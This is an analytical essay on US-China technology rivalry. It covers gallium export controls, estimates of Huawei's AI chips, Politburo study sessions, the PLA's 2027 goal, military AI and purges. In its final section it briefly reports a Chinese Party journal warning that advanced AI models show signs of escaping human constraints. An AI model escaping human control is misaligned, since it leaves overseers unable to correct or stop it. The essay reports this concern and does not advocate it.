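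Up to 2025, then, the controls were costly but did not cripple American industry. It is harder to say whether the high prices will end China's monopoly. Kumar and Kotasthane distinguish goods that only one country can make from goods that one country makes most cheaply. Gallium belongs to the second group, since many alumina refineries could extract it, whereas very few companies can build the most advanced chipmaking machines. If they are right, American leverage over chips should outlast Chinese leverage over gallium.

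In *Beyond Rare Earths*, Hart and his coauthors are less confident that the market will solve the problem. They counted planned projects abroad that could produce up to 170 tonnes a year, but Beijing might flood the market and ruin a new producer. That threat is credible because, according to Schnebele's data, China can produce 1,600 tonnes a year and has about 700 tonnes of unused capacity, about four times what all those projects could produce. China also has the best extraction resin. One Chinese company, Sunresin, makes as much as 90% of the world's supply, and industry sources reported that its exports had stopped.

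For this reason the brief recommended that the United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada jointly buy gallium from new producers and guarantee them a minimum price. It also called for public money to add gallium recovery to existing refineries, a shared database, and faster permits for projects in allied countries. Kumar and Kotasthane also list price floors as a remedy. A guaranteed buyer can help even before a plant opens. In July 2026 the Greek company METLEN agreed to sell about a quarter of its planned output to an American technology company, as Semiconductor Today's *Greece-based METLEN signs long-term commercial gallium supply agreement* reported. If the plant reaches its target of 50 tonnes a year, that contract would cover about two thirds of reported American use.

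The brief's fourth recommendation, a defence stockpile of at least 50 tonnes within five years, is less convincing. In CSIS's *Mineral Monopoly*, an illustrated version of the 2023 report, Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs had asked for enough to supply the defence industry for one year. The new target is more than two and a half times what all American companies report using annually. But gallium has a shelf life of only one year, according to the brief, so the government would have to keep selling and replacing the stock, or purify it again. By May 2026 Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs were warning that large government purchases could worsen the shortage.

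### Did China bargain well?

Beijing also wanted concessions, which consumption figures cannot measure. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) covers this question for rare earths, a different group of metals used in magnets and many other products. It surveyed 79 former US officials and China specialists online between December 1 and 18, 2025, most of whom had more than 20 years of experience. China processes 92% of the world's rare earths and makes 93% of rare-earth magnets, and its October 2025 rules required licences even for foreign goods with traces of Chinese material.

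Over two-thirds of the experts thought China had "played its hand well", while 23% thought it had overplayed it. The latter group generally argued that the restrictions pushed other countries towards Washington, which signed mineral agreements with Australia, Japan and three other countries just before the Busan meeting. Asked how long China could use its dominance, 52% of the experts said up to five more years and 30% said more than ten. Only 11% thought other countries could end that dominance within one or two years.

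The survey measured informed American opinion a few weeks after the truce. The published results don't include the number of people invited, so it is impossible to tell whether those who answered were typical. No Chinese officials took part, and none of the 17 questions was about chips or AI. Still, the experts' doubts about the truce fit what later happened with gallium. Among them, 34% expected neither side to keep its promises, and another 13% expected only the United States to keep its promises.

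### How far behind China's AI chips are

Hart has written much less about the American side of the exchange. The gallium reports present the chip controls as the cause of Beijing's retaliation but take no position on whether Washington should tighten or relax them. They mention that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had filed 2,000 gallium nitride patents by 2019. Hart appears to have published no view on sales of Nvidia chips to China, on Huawei's AI processors or on the chipmaker SMIC, but could have given one in an interview, since CSIS counts 96 news items on Hart's page.

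In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) measured Huawei's position with methods much like those of Hidden Reach. They used satellite images to study a site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI, a research group. They identified the cooling units on each building and calculated the power available for computers from how much heat the units could remove. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, assuming four months between sale and use.

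They estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these match roughly 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that researchers use as a common unit. Horinger is among the largest AI data centres in China, but this is only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Because the images don't show the chips themselves, the estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. The top of that range would be about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will not reach 141,000 until early 2028.

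The national gap is larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Huawei's main obstacle at present is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the two ratios implies a total gap of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. It is unclear how this fits with the estimate of 25, unless Huawei has a large stock of imported memory.

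China's AI companies can still do useful work with these chips. In early December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend processors, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek said the system was already serving large numbers of users and that its speed and cost were among the best in the world, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). The code is for inference (running a finished model), not for training a new one.

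Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reported that DeepSeek measured a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token (piece of a word) of an answer, with inputs averaging 98,400 tokens. That is fast, but the system had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input, so the chips had fewer than 3,000 new tokens to process on average. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher quoted in the article, said DeepSeek had not released every component of the full service. Zhong also expected that moving inference to Chinese chips would free some high-end processors for developing the next models.

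In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, an H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that bans give the Chinese market to Huawei, and that the United States gains when developers everywhere build on American chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues instead that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and would help its laboratories catch up with the leading American models. By Cottier and Bye's measure, that many H200s would equal about 37 Horingers, or more than four times the combined power of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026. Huang's argument would be stronger if Huawei had chips it could not sell, but Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI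 chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei could not meet demand within China. While that shortage lasts, most H200s would supplement Huawei's chips rather than replace them. Sales might still keep Chinese programmers accustomed to Nvidia's software, but that benefit is harder to measure, and DeepSeek's work on Ascend has probably already reduced it.

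## How does Hart read Beijing's plans for technology and the army?

Gallium prices and satellite images show what Beijing has done, but Hart reads Party documents to work out what it intends. In one of two 2021 articles for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, he counts the subjects that China's leaders study together. In the other, he interprets a single line in a five-year plan.

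### Counting what the Politburo studies

The Politburo, the small group of leaders at the top of the Communist Party, has held group study sessions since 2002. Usually an expert lectures and recommends policies, the members discuss them, and the Party's general secretary gives a speech. In *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, Hart (2021) treated the choice of subject as evidence of what the leaders cared about. Hart sorted all 151 sessions up to June 2021 into eleven categories or "other", and compared those held under Hu Jintao with those under Xi Jinping.

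| Subject | Hu (77 sessions) | Xi, to June 2021 (74 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Economics and finance | 18 | 9 |
| Party affairs | 10 | 17 |
| Security and military affairs | 4 | 9 |
| Foreign affairs | 0 | 6 |

Hart finds that the technology subjects the Politburo discussed became more specific under Xi. Hu's Politburo discussed broad matters such as the country's science strategy for 2020, while Xi's held sessions on single technologies: big data, AI, blockchain and quantum technology.

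Ministries act on these sessions. For example, blockchain guidelines from June 2021 cited Xi's speech at a session in October 2019. Xi has a lot of influence over the subjects, because he chairs many of the Party bodies that propose them and probably has the final say, so the sessions are a better guide to his priorities than to those of the Politburo as a whole.

The military figures are small, however. Hu held four sessions in ten years and Xi nine in about eight and a half, a difference of less than one session a year. Some were also scheduled around the PLA's anniversary on August 1. CSIS's translations of the official summaries show military sessions on July 24, 2023, July 31, 2024 and July 30, 2026.

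The results also depend on how the sessions are categorized. Hart found no session under Hu on foreign affairs, but Choi (2024), in *From Hu's Outward-Looking Pragmatism to Xi's Ambitious Nationalist Leninism*, studied the same kind of sessions and called Hu's agenda outward-looking. A footnote in Hart's article may explain the difference. Several of Hu's sessions compared China with other countries, and Hart did not count those as foreign affairs.

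### The AI session of April 2025

Hart does not appear to have written about the Politburo's session on AI of April 25, 2025, so the following application of the method is not Hart's own. Hart's scheme would count it as one session on science and technology, and it covered a single technology, as Hart would have expected under Xi. It was also the first session on AI since October 2018. A simple count of sessions would understate how much leaders care about AI, because the Politburo held about 50 sessions in between, at eight a year, while Beijing put a lot of money and planning into AI.

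According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi admitted that China had gaps to close, called for breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic software, and wanted the work to be "strongly oriented toward applications". An anonymous writer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, compared this summary with the one from 2018. Much of it was the same, including the worry about weak basic research and the confidence in China's data and large market, but the 2025 summary put far more emphasis on applications. Four months after the session, Beijing published its AI+ initiative, which focuses on applying AI.

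This was a good signal of where policy was going, though officials may already have been drafting the initiative. ChinaTalk's writer thought that study sessions usually publicise settled views rather than produce new ones, since the organisers can spend three months preparing and hold up to three rehearsals. Sinocism, another newsletter, went further and described the session as more evidence that China and the United States had passed "the point of no return" in building separate AI systems. The summary supports only part of this. It shows that Xi wanted Chinese chips and software, but Chinese companies were still trying to buy American chips long afterwards.

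Xinhua's summary of the AI session doesn't mention the army. But at the military session of July 2026, Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for an "intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). That session would fall under security and military affairs in Hart's scheme, so anyone counting technology sessions would miss it.

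### What the 2027 goal means

In October 2020 the Party announced a military goal for 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary, and the five-year plan of March 2021 repeated it. In *China’s 2027 Goal Marks the PLA’s Centennial, Not an Expedited Military Modernization*, Hart, Glaser and Funaiole (2021) disputed the claim by several newspapers and the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd that this meant China would now complete its military modernisation in 2027 instead of 2035.

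Their argument starts from the Party's practice, since 1997, of planning modernisation in three steps. In Xi's 2017 version, the steps ended in 2020, 2035 and the middle of the century. Once 2020 had passed, the Party needed a new first step, and it chose 2027. The same five-year plan also kept the goal of basically completing modernisation by 2035, which would make little sense if 2027 had replaced it. Xi told military delegates in March 2021 that a new three-step arrangement was beginning.

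The July 2026 session fits this reading. Xi told the PLA to meet its 2027 goals and to make "decisive progress" towards basic modernisation, which is still a separate aim.

But the evidence doesn't show that the PLA is meant to continue at the same speed. Ren Guoqiang, a defence ministry spokesman, described four elements of the goal, and the first two begin with "accelerating". The final date can stay the same while the work before it speeds up. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Three Pillars Underpinning the 2027 Centennial Military Building Goal* reported that Timothy Heath of RAND, another American research institute, sees the goal as an attempt to speed up reform.

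Intelligentization, the PLA's term for building AI and autonomous systems into how it fights, is part of the first element. Ren spoke of combining it with mechanization (modern ships, tanks and aircraft) and informatization (the networks that connect them). Hart, Glaser and Funaiole expected this combination to be a crucial focus up to 2027. They reported no target for it, such as a number of autonomous vehicles or a list of tasks for AI to perform. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to judge in 2027 whether the PLA has met this part of the goal.

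The article didn't mention Taiwan, which has since dominated discussion of the date. Hart also co-wrote a late-2021 follow-up, CSIS's *Conflating Chinese Military Modernization Goals with a Timeline for Compelling Taiwan*, which separated the ability to invade from the intention to do so. Treating 2027 as the date of an invasion could make Taiwan feel safe before then and lead the United States to spend on forces it can use soon when it should be developing new ones for the 2030s.

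*The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) argued that the PLA wants to be able to annex Taiwan by 2027 even if the United States intervenes. This goes well beyond the 2021 article in the capability it specifies, but it does not contradict the distinction between ability and intention. Thomas Christensen, a political scientist at Columbia University, made the same distinction in CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, a collection of essays from early 2026. He wrote that Xi had reportedly ordered the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, and that this was apparently a goal for capability and not a deadline for action.

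### AI and drones in the PLA

Hart has said little in public about military AI since 2021. At the parade in Beijing on September 3, 2025, the PLA showed uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial drones and autonomous jets designed to fly beside piloted ones. It also showed the AJX002, a large new submarine drone that state media described as capable of "autonomous detection and identification", PBS reported. Hart discussed the parade that day in a 15-minute webcast with Heather Williams, who directs CSIS's work on nuclear issues. The announcement, CSIS's *China's Victory Day Military Parade* (2025), listed conventional weapons, nuclear forces and China's partners as topics but did not mention AI or drones. Hart appears to have published no remark on the parade's drones and no position on autonomous weapons in general.

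Specialists at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have much better evidence. For *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article, they examined thousands of the PLA's requests to companies and laboratories for equipment. They found that the PLA was developing AI to pilot combat vehicles, track ships, detect cyberattacks, choose targets and produce deepfakes. Many requests set short deadlines, which suggests that the PLA prefers running many cheap experiments to waiting for a breakthrough.

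A request shows what an army wants but doesn't prove that the army has it. CSET's *The big threat left out of Xi’s parade* (2025) describes a related study of 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Contract notices are stronger evidence because a supplier has at least agreed to do the work. Suppliers' claims need more caution. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), the state company CETC claims that one person can control a swarm of 96 drones, and that the drones can finish a mission together even without a signal. Engineers made the claim about the lost signal in a state media video, and an enemy who jams signals would be a much harder test.

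The CSET researchers also explained why buying drones is easier than using them well. In Ukraine, training operators quickly and keeping them from destroying their own side's drones have mattered as much as the technology. Military AI also needs data that can't be collected from the internet, such as the electronic signatures of enemy radars, and the PLA has little combat experience to gather it from. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's AI Ambitions* (2025), Chinese officers are still debating whether AI should be a core capability or a supplement.

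### How the purges affect new technology

All this requires competent officers, and Xi has been removing them. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who were missing or potentially purged. Hart is the second of the report's eight authors. CSIS (2026) credits the database behind the report to the China Power Project team and does not name Hart.

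Nearly two thirds of the 101 cases are inferred from officers missing meetings the authors expected them to attend. Some of these officers may return, but the confirmed cases include most of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. On January 24, 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of the PLA's top general, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, who ran the joint staff. That left Xi and one general on the commission.

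Neither the report nor the database measures the effect on technology, so any link has to be inferred. Of 52 leading posts, only 11 had a permanent holder and 23 had an acting one. Lin and colleagues judged that acting commanders could keep up daily operations, but doubted that they had the authority or experience to make larger changes. Reorganising units around drones and AI would be such a change. The PLA also held only six exercises with Russia in 2025, down from 14, and none combined several services. Armies normally use complex exercises to test whether their new systems work together.

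The purges have mostly spared the branches that matter most for AI. The commanders of the Cyberspace Force, the Aerospace Force and the Information Support Force, which runs the PLA's networks, were all still in their posts in February 2026. The Rocket Force, by contrast, where investigators were looking into corrupt purchasing, had lost all four of its past commanders to the purges.

In an essay for CSIS's collection, Hart suggested the purges could eventually help. He called Xi "hell-bent" on an intelligentized PLA and thought Xi might promote younger officers with practical experience of AI and similar systems. Joel Wuthnow of the National Defense University also expected the next generation to be better educated and more comfortable with technology. But Taylor Fravel of MIT noted that officers typically spend three to five years in a grade before promotion, so this turnover could take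 until the 2030s unless Xi skips steps.

Hart also told The Cipher Brief in February 2026 that Xi's first priority in choosing commanders was loyalty, ahead of competence. That could hurt technology in particular. Christensen warned that new generals will have a strong reason to pass only good news to Xi, and if an officer is afraid to report a failed test, the failure will come to light only in a war. The CSET researchers saw a related danger that China's leaders, who distrust their own chain of command, may use AI to make up for weak officers, who would be poor judges of its advice.

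In the survey that Hart and three colleagues ran in December 2025, about 57% of the experts thought the purges had a major impact but would not prevent China from using significant force in the next two years, while only 13% thought they would. Lin and colleagues took this as a sign that political needs, not readiness, would decide whether China used force. But the experts answered before Zhang and Liu fell, and might be more doubtful now. Hart told The Cipher Brief two months later, "You don't choose to go to war with half of your commanders missing." About half a dozen other experts told the same outlet that the 2027 time frame no longer applied.

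Their views conflict less than they seem to. "Significant force" could mean a blockade, which Christensen considered relatively easy for China, while the later doubts were mostly about an invasion. Xi also doesn't seem to have given up on the 2027 date. Tang (2026) found in *More Information Links Zhang Youxia’s Purge to 2027 Preparations* that the PLA's own newspaper linked Zhang's fall to a disagreement over how fast to prepare for it.

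### Beijing's AI rules

At the April 2025 AI session, Xi called AI's risks "unprecedented" and asked for faster work on laws, along with systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk's writer considered this more specific than earlier policy statements but wanted to see action. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (ifeng, 2026).

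The same month, the Party's theory journal Qiushi published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

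Hart appears to have published nothing on AI safety or on China's AI laws. But in the 2027 article, Hart, Glaser and Funaiole gave more weight to Xi's speeches and the five-year plan than to a colonel's commentary. Judged the same way, the essay is good evidence that the Party takes loss of control seriously enough to discuss it in its leading journal. It commits Beijing to less than Xi's milder remarks of 2025 do, and neither the essay nor those remarks have the force of law.
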